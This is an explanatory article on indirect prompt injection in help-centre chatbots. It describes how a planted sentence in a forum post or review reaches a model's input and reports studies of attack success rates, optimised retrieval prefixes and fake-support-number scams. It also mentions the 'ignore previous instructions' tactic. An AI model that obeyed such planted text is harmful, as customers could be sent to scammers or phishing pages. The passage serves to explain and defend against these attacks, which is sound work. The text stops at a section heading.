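# Indirect prompt injection through customer-written content in help-centre assistants

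## How a help-centre assistant uses what customers write

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT. The attacker leaves an instruction in a document, rather than giving it to the model directly, and waits for the model to process the document while doing a job for someone else.

Many companies run a help-centre assistant, a chatbot that answers customers from the company's support content. Staff write much of that content, but some help centres also include reviews, comments, forum answers, community articles and uploaded files from customers. An assistant that draws on this customer-written content may follow an instruction in one customer's text while answering another customer.

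Whether a help-centre assistant uses what customers write depends largely on how the system is built, so this section follows a single question through one example. Brindle, an invented maker of home routers, has a help centre with articles by staff and a community forum where anyone with an account can post. A customer types into the chat window: "My router keeps dropping out, even after a reset. How do I get a refund?"

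### From a post to an answer

A language model knows little about Brindle's routers or its refund policy, so long before she typed that, software had to collect the help centre's text. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without much expertise, and found them on more than 10,000 websites. Most come with a scraper, a program that visits the site's pages, strips out the HTML markup and keeps the plain text. The crawler for Fin, Intercom's support bot, works similarly. According to Sher's *Sync and manage websites*, it takes every linked sub-page in the sections that staff select and by default drops navigation, headers, footers, pop-ups, scripts and inline images. The default exclusions don't include comments, so staff who want to leave them out have to exclude them by page address or page element.

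The age of the collected copy varies. Fin's crawler usually runs once a week. An AI agent from Zendesk, another large support vendor, searches a connected Zendesk help centre live, but its copy of outside sources dates from the last sync, which usually runs every 24 hours, according to Zendesk's *Importing knowledge sources for an advanced AI agent*. When an assistant relies on a stored copy, a new post may take days to reach it, and it may keep using a deleted post until the next scheduled or manual sync. Some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined can skip the stored copy and paste the text of the page the visitor has open directly into the model's input, so a comment could take effect a minute after its author posts it.

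Next, software cuts the stored text into chunks, the short passages that the system will later search. Kaya and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an overlap of 300 in their test set-up, to match a common OpenAI search tool. Once the text is cut, a chunk from the middle of a forum thread may not include the username above it or the heading that marked the page as a forum.

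The next step, retrieval, picks passages for a given question. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) describes how Intercom does this. One model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The same model turns each incoming question into a vector, and the system fetches the 40 passages whose vectors are most similar to it. A more sophisticated model re-orders those passages by relevance, and the system keeps only the top 5 to 10 or so. Intercom trained its current retrieval model on data from about two million real customer questions, using as good examples the passages that Fin had used in its answers and that had scored well for relevance. In Patel's description, nothing in this process depends on who wrote a passage, so a forum reply that closely matches the question can outrank a staff article that matches it loosely. For the Brindle customer,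 the search might return the official refund policy, an article about resets and three or four forum replies that mention refunds.

(Not every system retrieves. Some plugins copy a whole source into the input each time, and one relied on fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself on the company's text.)

Now the system puts together the model input. Coveo's *About Relevance Generative Answering (RGA)* gives the recipe for one commercial product: a detailed instruction, the customer's query and the relevant chunks. Each piece goes in under a message role, a tag that tells the model who the piece comes from. There are four of them in common use:

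- *system*, for the standing instructions of the company that runs the chatbot
- *user*, for the customer's messages
- *assistant*, for the model's own earlier replies
- *tool*, for material that another program returned, such as search results

Providers train their models to give system messages the most authority and to put less trust in user and tool messages. Under this training, called the instruction hierarchy, retrieved text belongs in the tool role. Kaya and colleagues found 15 plugins whose scrapers picked up customer-written text, and only one put it there. Three used the user role, four the assistant role, and seven the system role. On a site with one of those seven, a stranger's forum reply reaches the model in the same role as the company's own rules. The team could not see the actual requests for most of the commercial plugins, so they inferred the role by questioning the chatbot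 and taking the majority of five answers, and a count or two may be off. The figures cover the cheaper end of the market and leave out Zendesk, Intercom and Tidio, which the team considered generally less prone to such faults.

Even the right role can't distinguish Brindle's refund policy from a forum reply about refunds, because a role records the channel through which a text arrived, and both arrive through the same one. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that the model processes its instructions, the retrieved documents and the customer's message as a single stream of tokens, with no mechanism at run time for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content. That seems slightly too strong, since role tags are an attempt at such a mechanism. But the tags are also tokens, and training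 makes the model likely, but not certain, to heed them.

Finally, the model writes its answer, which the customer reads in Brindle's chat window under Brindle's name. If the answer is odd, staff may have trouble finding out why. Thirteen of the 15 exposed plugins showed the site owner only the customer's messages and the chatbot's replies, not the passages the model had been given.

### Where customers can write

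Reviews and comments are the best-documented way for customer-written text to reach an assistant. Kaya and colleagues set up test pages containing third-party text, and the scrapers of 15 chatbot plugins collected it with the rest of the page. The researchers also checked 100 online shops and found that in 13 of them the live chatbot could already recount what reviewers had written.

Larger platforms index community posts on purpose. Zendesk's search feature generates an answer from the best-matching articles and community posts (Zendesk, *How does AI generative search choose which article to pull information from*). Gainsight, which makes software for customer forums, has a similar feature. *AI Answers in Customer Communities* (mdfahd, 2026) describes answers that combine community posts, product documentation and other connected content, and *New Forethought AI Agent in Gainsight Community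 (Beta)* (kcronin, 2026) announced a version that customers can ask follow-up questions. Workato's *AgentX Support* also lists community content among its sources. Amazon's shopping assistant, which was called Rufus until it became Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, is similar. Amazon says it draws on customer reviews and community questions and answers, and that when a shopper asks about a product from its own page, the reply is based on those two sources and the listing details.

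Help-centre assistants use customer posts because customers often know things that staff have not written up, and they report new faults quickly on forums. One community manager who replied to the mdfahd post had just merged several threads about a known problem into one, with an official update, and found that the AI answer featured the merged thread at once. The manager was delighted and asked only for a small change, to make it easier to tell which links came from community discussions and which from documentation.

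Other routes are narrower. For Zendesk's AI agents, as opposed to its search feature, companies had to extract community posts by hand and upload them as a file, which gave an employee the chance to look at them first, according to Zendesk's *Can AI agents search for answers outside of my help center* as it stood in November 2025. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* lists past support conversations, much of which customers write, among Fin's possible sources. Files are probably the least direct route. Tidio's *Lyro a quick setup* includes PDFs and spreadsheets among the six kinds of source its assistant Lyro accepts, but staff add them, so a customer's attachment would normally get in only through an employee. Kaya and colleagues add contact forms, social media feeds, community wikis, guest blog posts and support threads, any of which can end up on a page that a crawler visits.

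On a typical site, reviews, comments and forum posts are the first places to worry about because they are public, crawlers find them easily, and several vendors advertise them as a source.

### What indirect prompt injection is, and what it is not

Indirect prompt injection here means an attack in which a language model follows a planted instruction, which is text an attacker has put in material the model reads, rather than an instruction from its operator or user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, people who worked on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches outside text and gives it to a model, the distinction between data and instructions becomes unclear, and someone with no access to the application can plant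 an instruction where the application is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the same idea in terms of authority, saying that permission to publish content does not include authority to direct somebody else's agent. A Brindle forum account lets its holder post, but it was never meant to give him a say in what the chatbot tells other people.

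Four neighbouring things are easy to confuse with it.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, describes users who talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling them a vehicle for one dollar (the dealership declined to honour the deal). Such an attack affects only the attacker's own conversation. A planted instruction, by contrast, stays in the knowledge base, where it can reach users who have done nothing unusual. Ahmed and colleagues note that a single poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

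*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to break its maker's safety rules. Kaya and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two parties, the model provider and a user who wants to get round its safeguards, while prompt injection also involves the company that built the application. The injected instruction may be one the model's maker would not object to. Recommending a phone number, for example, breaks no safety rule and is harmful only because the number is not Brindle's. Usage varies, however, and Ahmed and colleagues class as direct injection some persona tricks that others would call jailbreaks.

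Indirect prompt injection closely resembles stored *cross-site scripting*, an older attack in which someone posts a comment containing program code and the browsers of later visitors run it. In both attacks, the attacker leaves something on a page that takes effect when an innocent visitor comes along. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. However, the defence against cross-site scripting does not work against prompt injection. Browsers follow a formal grammar, so a site can convert the characters that signal code into harmless equivalents, and the comment then appears as ordinary text. A planted instruction is already ordinary text, so a forum with perfect protection against scripting can still be vulnerable to it.

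The last related problem is *false content*: a wrong statement, such as a fake phone number, that contains no instruction to the assistant. An assistant that repeats the statement is doing its normal job with bad material and has not been hijacked. A customer who read the same post on the forum would be misled in the same way.

### Four passages on the Brindle forum

Suppose four replies on Brindle's forum come up when people ask about resets and refunds. The phone number is a placeholder, and the table describes the attacker's sentence without quoting it.

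| Passage | What the post contains | Whom it addresses | Visible on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A genuine tip: "hold the reset button for ten seconds" | The customer | Yes |
| B | A false statement of fact: that Brindle's refund line is 555-0142 | The customer | Yes |
| C | A sentence telling the assistant to recommend 555-0142 for refunds | The assistant | Yes |
| D | The same sentence as in C | The assistant | No |

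B is false content. C and D are planted instructions, and they may be identical to the model. They differ only in what people can see, because D is in the model input but not in the page view, which is the post as a browser displays it to customers. Formatting can hide text from the page view in several ways.

Passage A looks easy, but instructions like it are what make support content an awkward case. A newspaper article consists mostly of statements, so an order in it stands out a little, whereas a help centre is full of orders such as "hold the button", "unplug the cable", "open the settings page" and "enter the code on the label". An assistant that distrusted every imperative in its retrieved text could say little, and it would make no sense for the assistant to carry them all out itself. It should pass A's instruction on to the customer, because A addresses the customer, and do nothing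 with C. Both are imperatives from a customer who posted on a public forum, and both turn up in answer to a reasonable question.

The addressee helps to tell them apart, but not always. Brindle's staff might write "send refund requests to the returns form" as policy in an article that they expect the assistant to use, but the same words in a forum reply would be a stranger's attempt to set policy. After scraping and chunking, the model's input may contain nothing that shows which of the two it has.

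## How one customer's post can steer another customer's answer

Passage C on the Brindle forum tells the assistant to recommend 555-0142 for refunds. Before that sentence can change what another customer reads, three things have to be true:

1. Customer text reaches the index, the stored collection of chunks that the assistant searches.
2. The search picks the planted passage for an ordinary question from somebody who has never seen it.
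3. The model follows the instruction in the passage.

The attack fails if any of these is false, so each needs its own evidence. Most research has tested whether models follow planted instructions. As Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), many earlier experiments guaranteed that the model would see the malicious text, for instance by putting it in the user's latest email and having the user ask about that email. Such tests don't show whether the system would retrieve a planted passage without that setup.

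### Customer text reaches the index

Customer-written text often reaches chatbots on small websites. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins collected third-party text from test pages, then checked live sites. They randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot built on the most widely used of the plugins and examined them by hand. Forty-one of the shops let customers submit reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of those 36 chatbots a few questions, such as why a particular customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen chatbots replied with specific details from the reviews.

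The paper reports this as 13% of shops, but for a company that already publishes reviews, the more relevant figure is 36% (13 of 36). Both figures are probably too low, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions, and several chatbots refused to discuss specific customers even though the reviews may have been in their input. On the other hand, all 100 shops used the same plugin, and the questions practically asked for a review by name, which made the reviews easy to retrieve. For ethical reasons, the team planted nothing on live sites, so the audit shows that customer reviews can reach the chatbot's input on a fair number of shops, but not whether anyone has exploited this.

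Kaya and colleagues found the 17 plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025, though only 125 of the 200 sites they spot-checked had a chatbot that answered. They told the makers of the two most popular WordPress and general-purpose plugins about the risk from scraped customer text, but neither had taken steps to reduce it when the paper appeared.

The study didn't cover Zendesk, Intercom or Tidio, so the best evidence for them is what each company publishes about its own product. This is weaker than a test because a list of sources doesn't always make clear what the software reads from a page.

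Zendesk's search feature uses community posts, but its AI agents draw on a fairly restricted set of sources. The Essential and legacy versions could use only help-centre articles until November 17, 2025, when Zendesk (2025) announced that companies could add outside content. For its advanced agents, Zendesk now lists help centres and external content brought in through a web crawler or a connector, but not community posts or comments under articles. A company could presumably still point the crawler at a public forum, and the agent would then search whatever customers had written there.

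Aisera's *Zendesk Community Posts* describes a connector that copies community posts and their comments from Zendesk into Aisera's assistant. The connector imports them as "Knowledge Base Articles", a name that would also fit articles written by staff. Unless the company separately records where each item came from, a forum reply and an official policy end up in the same category.

Intercom's Fin has no source type for community forums. Sher, in *Add your content for Fin AI Agent*, lists articles, short snippets, uploaded documents and connections to about eight outside systems such as Notion and Salesforce, and staff normally write the content in all of these. Customer-written text is more likely to reach Fin through the website sync, because Intercom suggests it for blog posts, among other things, and blogs often have comments. Many sites load comments with a script, so a simple crawler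 would miss them. But according to Sher, Fin's crawler switches by default to a full browser when it detects that a site needs one, so it may well collect those comments. The crawler also now takes in images by default, which it used to drop. Intercom advises staff to select pages with support content and avoid product listings, and a company that follows this advice would leave out most reviews.

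Imported support tickets are a less obvious route. Tidio's assistant Lyro can import old tickets from Zendesk once the company has arranged the details with Tidio, according to Tidio's *How to import knowledge from your existing system into Lyro*. A ticket usually opens with a message from a customer. Unlike a forum reply, it never appears on a public page, so forum moderators and other customers can't notice anything strange in it.

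Customer text tends to get into the small-site plugins unless somebody stops it. It mostly gets into the larger vendors' assistants when staff select a source that contains it, perhaps without realising. To check whether its own chatbot uses customer text, a company can fairly easily ask it about something that only a customer has written.

### The search picks it for an innocent question

The search ranks chunks by how closely their vectors match the vector of the question. An embedding model produces the vectors, and the usual measure of how closely two of them agree in direction is cosine similarity:

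similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The vector for the question is q, and the vector for the passage is p. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives q · p, which is then divided by the vectors' lengths, |q| and |p|, so that only their directions affect the score. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a perfect match would score 1. The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top K, where K is a small number that the developer chooses.

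A planted passage therefore only has to outscore the passage that would otherwise have come K-th. Suppose K is 5 and the five best other passages for the Brindle customer's refund question score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.70 (invented numbers). The official refund policy may well be the one at 0.81, but passage C still gets into the model's input with a score of 0.71.

#### How hard it is to get into the top five

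Chang and colleagues measured this on 11 public collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. The collections cover subjects such as finance, medicine and general web questions, and range from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, the team took 100 questions, added one malicious text per question, and checked whether it appeared in the first five results. Malicious texts that had not been specially prepared never appeared there in any collection.

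That result offers limited reassurance because the test was hard for the attacker. The malicious text ordered the model to give one fixed answer to every question, so it was unrelated to finance, medicine or any other subject being asked about. In one comparison, such texts scored as low as about −0.1 against the question. An attacker on a support forum is unlikely to write like that. He can reply in a thread about refunds, repeat the problem in a customer's words, add a genuine tip, and put the planted sentence after it. Kaya and colleagues built their test comment similarly, with the product's name and a word of praise before the instruction.

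Chang and colleagues then tested a more elaborate attack that splits the malicious text into a short prefix, which serves only to get the passage retrieved, and the instruction itself. To find the prefix, a program tries thousands of short strings, gets the resulting vectors from the embedding model, keeps the strings that bring the passage closest to the target question, and uses them to choose the next batch. The attacker needs only to be able to send text to the embedding model, access that anyone can buy, and doesn't need to see the company's documents or the model's inner workings. The search cost about 21 cents per question at OpenAI's prices.

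With a prefix of 5 to 10 tokens, the text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the 11 collections. The harder collections needed about 15 tokens, with success rates typically above 80%. The team also tried eight embedding models on a collection of financial questions, and the newer, larger and commercial ones were no safer than the rest.

#### One post against many articles

A help centre may have hundreds of staff-written articles, many of them about the customer's question. Why would a single forum reply influence the assistant's answer despite them?

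The number of articles matters very little. Chang and colleagues' attack succeeded as easily in a collection of 5.4 million documents as in one of 36,000. It was more likely to fail when the best genuine documents closely matched the question, which the researchers measured by the score of the fifth-ranked one. In the medical collection, where this score averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth genuine passage scored about 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded, and as high as 0.82 when it failed.

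The objection is partly right. If Brindle has several staff passages that answer the refund question directly, a forum reply has to match the question very well to be retrieved. Overlapping chunks help, because one good article can take up two or three of the retrieved places with nearly the same text. But a company has this protection only on topics its staff have covered thoroughly. When a new fault appears, or a customer asks about an odd combination of products, customers' posts may be the only close match. Companies index forum content to answer such questions.

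The optimised prefix also looks less practical for an attacker on a help centre than the headline figures suggest, for several reasons:

- The attacker has to guess which embedding model the company uses. A prefix that the team tuned on one small open model got its passage retrieved only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models they tried.
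- The prefix may end up in the wrong place. On OpenAI's model, a prefix that worked 80% of the time at the start of the text almost never worked once the team moved it 20 tokens further in. A forum user doesn't control where the software cuts the thread into chunks.
- Each prefix targets one wording of one question. A customer who asks the same thing differently produces a somewhat different vector.
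- The search chooses the tokens for their effect on the vector and not for their meaning, so the result need not read like anything a person would write. A moderator might notice it.

These tests also ranked passages by cosine similarity alone, whereas Fin uses a second model to re-order the candidates. That model might rank a strange-looking passage lower, but there is no obvious reason it would do the same to a sensible reply with one extra sentence.

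#### Guessing the question

The need to know the question in advance goes back at least to PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages before it answers.) In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds passages to the collection that are likely to be retrieved for that question and make the answer look right. One simple way to get such a passage retrieved is to begin it with the question itself. PoisonedRAG plants false content, but a planted instruction also has to be retrieved by the same search.

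In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put PoisonedRAG's average success rate at 92%. Chang and colleagues give 58% when the attacker can add only one passage, using general-knowledge questions and an older open model. The set-ups differ too much for the gap to mean much, but the one-passage case is closer to the situation of someone with a single forum post.

Wang and colleagues consider the method impractical because users' questions are unpredictable. They instead attach a few words to every question before it reaches the system, so that the search finds the attacker's passages whatever the user asked. This requires control over a browser plugin or a server between the user and the chatbot, which a customer who can only post on a forum does not have.

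An attacker can often predict what customers will ask a help-centre assistant, because support questions repeat and a public forum shows which ones are most common and how people phrase them. Someone who wants to reach Brindle customers with refund problems can be fairly sure that many of them will ask how to get a refund.

Ordinary good writing also helps a post get retrieved. Intercom tells staff whose articles don't come up in Fin's answers to use customers' phrasing, especially in the opening paragraph, and to keep each article to one topic. A customer's short forum reply often does both already. Nobody had optimised the reviews that the 13 shop chatbots recounted for retrieval, or the community manager's merged thread that an AI answer featured as soon as it existed. A relevant reply would probably come up about as often with a planted instruction in it as without one. These experiments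 didn't measure how often that would be on a typical help centre, which depends on the staff articles around the reply.

### The model follows it

The model receives the company's rules, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, with only role tags to tell them apart. Kaya and colleagues place prompt injection in a long history of injection attacks, all of which depend on control instructions and data sharing a channel.

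Model makers teach a model to respect the tags by training it on many examples in which a low-authority message tries to override the system message and the model refuses. The protection is therefore weakest in situations that the examples don't cover. An application that puts a forum reply under the system tag creates such a situation, because the examples taught the model to follow system messages. This is true even if the planted sentence is the same and only the tag has changed.

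#### The water-bottle experiment

To test how much the placement matters, Kaya and colleagues built a copy of a typical shop chatbot on their own computers. They loaded it with 35 product pages from a real seller of water bottles and gave it a web search tool like those some live chatbots have. They then added a comment to one of the product pages, telling the chatbot to search for a competing brand and show the results with links.

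The simulated customer was innocent and asked only about the product. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the model both ran the search for the competitor and included the links in its answer.

They varied four things:

- *The model.* There were 11 of them: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a mini version of each, and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro).
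- *The place of the retrieved text.* It could be added to the end of the system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions, or go in as a separate message under the system, assistant, user or tool role. The models from Anthropic and Google don't accept a second system message, so they had four placements and not five.
- *The wrapping.* The text went in either plain or between a pair of tags that marked it as data.
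- *The system prompt.* One version was basic. A hardened version told the chatbot to stay in its role and refuse unrelated tasks, and a third also prohibited coding. All three were modelled on prompts that the team had extracted from live chatbots.

Ten runs of each combination make 2,940 runs in total. The table gives the average attack success rate across the models for the basic and the hardened prompt.

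| Where the retrieved text went | Plain, basic prompt | Plain, hardened prompt | Wrapped, basic prompt | Wrapped, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 38% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| User message | 31% | 38% | 24% | 31% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| Tool message | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The tool role was the safest placement overall, and the team found that other placements raised the attack success rate by up to five times. Wrapped text in a separate system message had a 2% success rate, which is lower than the tool role's overall rate but covers only the OpenAI models. Under the same conditions, no attacks on those models succeeded when the text was in the tool role.

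Even the recommended set-up, with a hardened prompt and the text in the tool role, let through an average of roughly 5 to 10% of attacks across 11 models, but the rate varied widely between them. With plain text, the attack worked in three runs out of ten on GPT-4.1 mini, three on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It never worked on the other eight models. A company's own risk might therefore have been close to zero or closer to 30%, depending on which model it had picked.

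Ten runs without a successful attack don't prove that the assistant is safe. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing all ten times.

#### When better models did worse

The results for text at the end of the system prompt were close to all or nothing. With the basic prompt and plain text, the attack succeeded in all ten runs on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in nine on Claude Sonnet 4, and in five on GPT-4.1. It failed every time on the other six models.

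Kaya and colleagues attribute the results to larger and more advanced models being better at following additional instructions in a system prompt, including the attacker's. The role of size seems doubtful, since the large models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero while the small o4-mini scored ten. Age fits better because the models that did badly were mostly newer, though GPT-4.1 mini is an exception. Limited ability may also have protected some of the older models, because the attack counted only if the model used the search tool correctly and then reported the links.

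The system prompt, where retrieved text produced the worst results for the newest models, also seems to have been the most common place to put it. One of the two most popular plugins in the study adds retrieved text there, and the other probably does too. Together they were on about 11,000 of the 17,474 sites in April 2025.

#### Tags and stricter prompts

Wrapping content in tags helped with OpenAI's models. For a separate system message under the basic prompt, it cut the attack success rate from 38% to 8%. Kaya and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trains its models to ignore commands inside such tags, and they recommend that all plugins wrap content this way.

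The Gemini results don't support such a general recommendation. With the hardened prompt and the tool role, wrapping raised the attack's average success rate across the three Gemini models from 13% to 33%, mostly because successes on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from three to seven. In the assistant role, the average rose from 13% to 63%. With ten runs per combination, some of this may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from zero to nine successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the assistant role. Developers who use tags should test them on their particular model.

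The hardened prompts reduced attacks by 20 to 40% according to the team, again with exceptions. When the retrieved text was in a plain user message, GPT-4o resisted every attack under the basic prompt and then failed in nine runs out of ten under the hardened one. The paper doesn't explain this. (Stricter instructions for the search tool itself worked better than a stricter system prompt.)

The team wrote five versions of the planted comment with ChatGPT's help and kept the one that did best in trials on some of the models. In a smaller experiment, they also tried blunt commands with no pretext, which were sometimes about four times as effective as the original comment. The well-known tactic of telling the model to ignore its previous instructions worked least well, probably because model makers train against it. A determined attacker who tried many versions could therefore expect better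 results than those in the table.

Chang and colleagues got much higher rates with a different set of 11 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, which anyone can download and run. They gave the retrieved documents to the model directly. A single malicious document with an optimised prefix made most of the models give the attacker's fixed answer to nearly every question, in almost all of the 11 collections. Models with extra training in following instructions were generally more vulnerable than those without, and larger models were no safer. The attack was also simpler than the one on the water-bottle shop, because the model only had to say one word. The 6% in the table may not apply to a company that runs its own open model.

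### How far the results apply to current chatbots

Newer models have replaced all 11 that Kaya and colleagues tested, so the percentages they measured can't serve as failure rates for a chatbot a company installs now. The rates may have risen or fallen. Model makers train against attacks they know about, and the failure of the "ignore your instructions" approach suggests that this training works. But models have also become better at following instructions, which in the water-bottle experiment seemed to make things worse when the instructions were in the wrong place.

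The ranking of the placements should hold up longer than the percentages. The tool role does better because of how model makers train their models, and improving that training does little for a chatbot whose plugin puts forum replies alongside the company's own rules. For the same reason, a model maker's published resistance score would apply to a support chatbot only if the chatbot puts retrieved text where the maker expects it. The company would have to ask its vendor where the text goes, since most of the plugins' dashboards don't show it.

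Another reason to be careful with any such score is that a planted instruction is much less conspicuous among a help centre's ordinary instructions than in a news article or an email. A test that hides a command in an article or email measures whether the model notices something out of place.

The other is what the attacker wants. In a separate test of attacks typed directly into the chat, Kaya and colleagues found that a system prompt prohibiting coding completely stopped users from getting the chatbot to write code, but did little against attempts to misuse a tool. Results for one goal evidently don't transfer to another, and passage C has a different goal from either. It is meant to make a support chatbot give a customer a phone number for refunds. Support chatbots normally do this, so a rule about staying in its role gives the model no reason to refuse. This may make passage C easier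 to carry out than the attack on the water-bottle shop, although neither Kaya and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tested an attack quite like it.

A low success rate is also less comforting for a help centre than elsewhere, because the attacker posts once and the passage stays in the help centre. Suppose 400 people a month ask Brindle's assistant about refunds, the search picks passage C for half of them, and the model follows it in one case out of 20. Ten customers a month would then get the wrong number. If one of them complained and a staff member asked the assistant the same question five times, there would be at least a 77% chance that all five answers looked normal.

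## What harm a planted instruction can do

How much harm passage C can do depends mainly on what Brindle has connected its assistant to:

- An assistant that can only write text might give a customer a scammer's phone number, a link to a phishing page (a fake site that collects passwords or card details), a recommendation for a rival's product, or dangerous advice.
- An assistant that can also read customer records might disclose them.
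- An assistant with tools, meaning programs it can run to get things done, might pay a refund, send a message or change an account.

Researchers and journalists have documented scams, tests and attempted attacks relevant to each of these harms. None of the cases below is a confirmed attack on a live help-centre assistant through a customer's article or comment. The scams that cost people money involved general assistants such as Google's, and the most relevant attack on a company's own system was a test by researchers. But a real attack could easily go unnoticed, because many site owners can't see which passages the assistant used to write an answer.

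Some of the best-known stories about hijacked company chatbots also appear to be fake. In 2026, viral posts claimed that McDonald's support chatbot would debug computer code for free. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. A nearly identical story about Chipotle's chatbot had circulated in March, and a Chipotle spokesperson said that someone had Photoshopped the post and that the chatbot doesn't use generative AI. The Chipotle denial is more convincing because it comes from a named person and explains why the story couldn't be true, while the McDonald's denial relies on a single unnamed source. Both stories were about users typing into the chat, but a screenshot would be equally weak evidence of a planted instruction.

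### Assistants that can only write text

#### Fake support numbers

The best-documented harm is an AI giving someone a wrong phone number. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* quotes a Washington Post report about a man who searched Google for a cruise company's customer service line. He called the number in the AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows with its search results. A knowledgeable representative took his card details, and the next day he noticed charges he hadn't made, which came to $768 according to the AI Incident Database's *Alex Rivlin*. The reporter found the same number falsely listed as the hotline of other cruise companies, in both Google and ChatGPT.

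Scammers get such numbers into the answers partly through pages that anyone can write on. In December 2025, Aurascape, which sells AI security products, described a campaign in which scammers had put fake airline numbers in Yelp reviews, YouTube descriptions and documents on hacked government and university sites. They often laid the text out as a question and an answer so that a model could easily quote it. When Aurascape's researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number and labelled it as official. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) quotes Lily Ray, a search specialist, who also describes scammers flooding forums and other user-generated sites with fake numbers for major businesses.

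It's hard to tell how large the problem is. The firm Vigilance Security says one campaign targeted at least 374 companies through forum posts, reviews and PDFs, but this is the firm's own count and not an independent census, as IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out. Telephone records are better evidence that people call fake support numbers. In the autumn of 2026, two telecom companies registered over 5,000 calls to three fake airline support numbers in Norway, more than 900 of them longer than ten minutes, according to Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support*. But the scammers had also spread the numbers on Instagram and fake websites, so an unknown share of the callers never saw an AI answer.

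The scam is older than chatbots. Graphika, a firm that investigated fake support lines for payment apps, traced one of the numbers back to at least November 2016. An AI summary has since presented this number next to legitimate guidance, where users were less likely to suspect it.

These cases are good evidence for the last part of the chain, where a wrong number in an answer leads to a loss, but they aren't evidence about planted instructions. Aurascape explicitly rules out prompt injection in the campaign it describes, so the assistants repeated false content, like passage B.

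A false statement can work by itself, but adding an instruction would probably help the attacker in some cases. Aurascape also found assistants that gave the correct airline number even though they had drawn on pages containing scam numbers. On Brindle's help centre, passage B would often compete with a staff article that gives the real refund line. Passage C tells the model which number to recommend, so it might work where the model would otherwise choose the official number. Nobody seems to have tested the two side by side.

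The sensible advice given in these cases would also protect Brindle's customers less, because they are already on Brindle's official website when they ask its assistant. Aurascape advises travellers to confirm a company's phone number on its official website or app, and the head of fraud at Telenor, one of the telecom companies, told people not to use AI answers to find phone numbers at all.

In the earlier example, ten Brindle customers a month got the wrong number. If all ten called it and each lost $768, scammers would take $7,680 a month through one forum reply. The real figure would be lower, because some people wouldn't call and some card issuers would stop the charge. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a traveller who nearly lost $4,500 before the card issuer stopped the charge.

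#### Phishing links

A bad link works much like a bad number. A customer asks where to request a refund, the assistant's answer includes the bad link, and she types her password or card number into the page it opens.

General assistants sometimes recommend risky sites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* relays a Guardian report about shoppers who lost money after ChatGPT led them to copies of well-known shops. The researchers suspected that scammers had deliberately planted material for AI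 systems to find, but didn't show this, and a fake shop could also turn up in an answer because it looks like a real one.

At least one phishing site has included an instruction clearly meant to make AI systems promote it. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a site that impersonated a well-known betting platform. Visible text in its footer urged AI systems to recommend the site as the only trusted source. Unit 42 doesn't report whether any assistant did so.

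#### A rival's product

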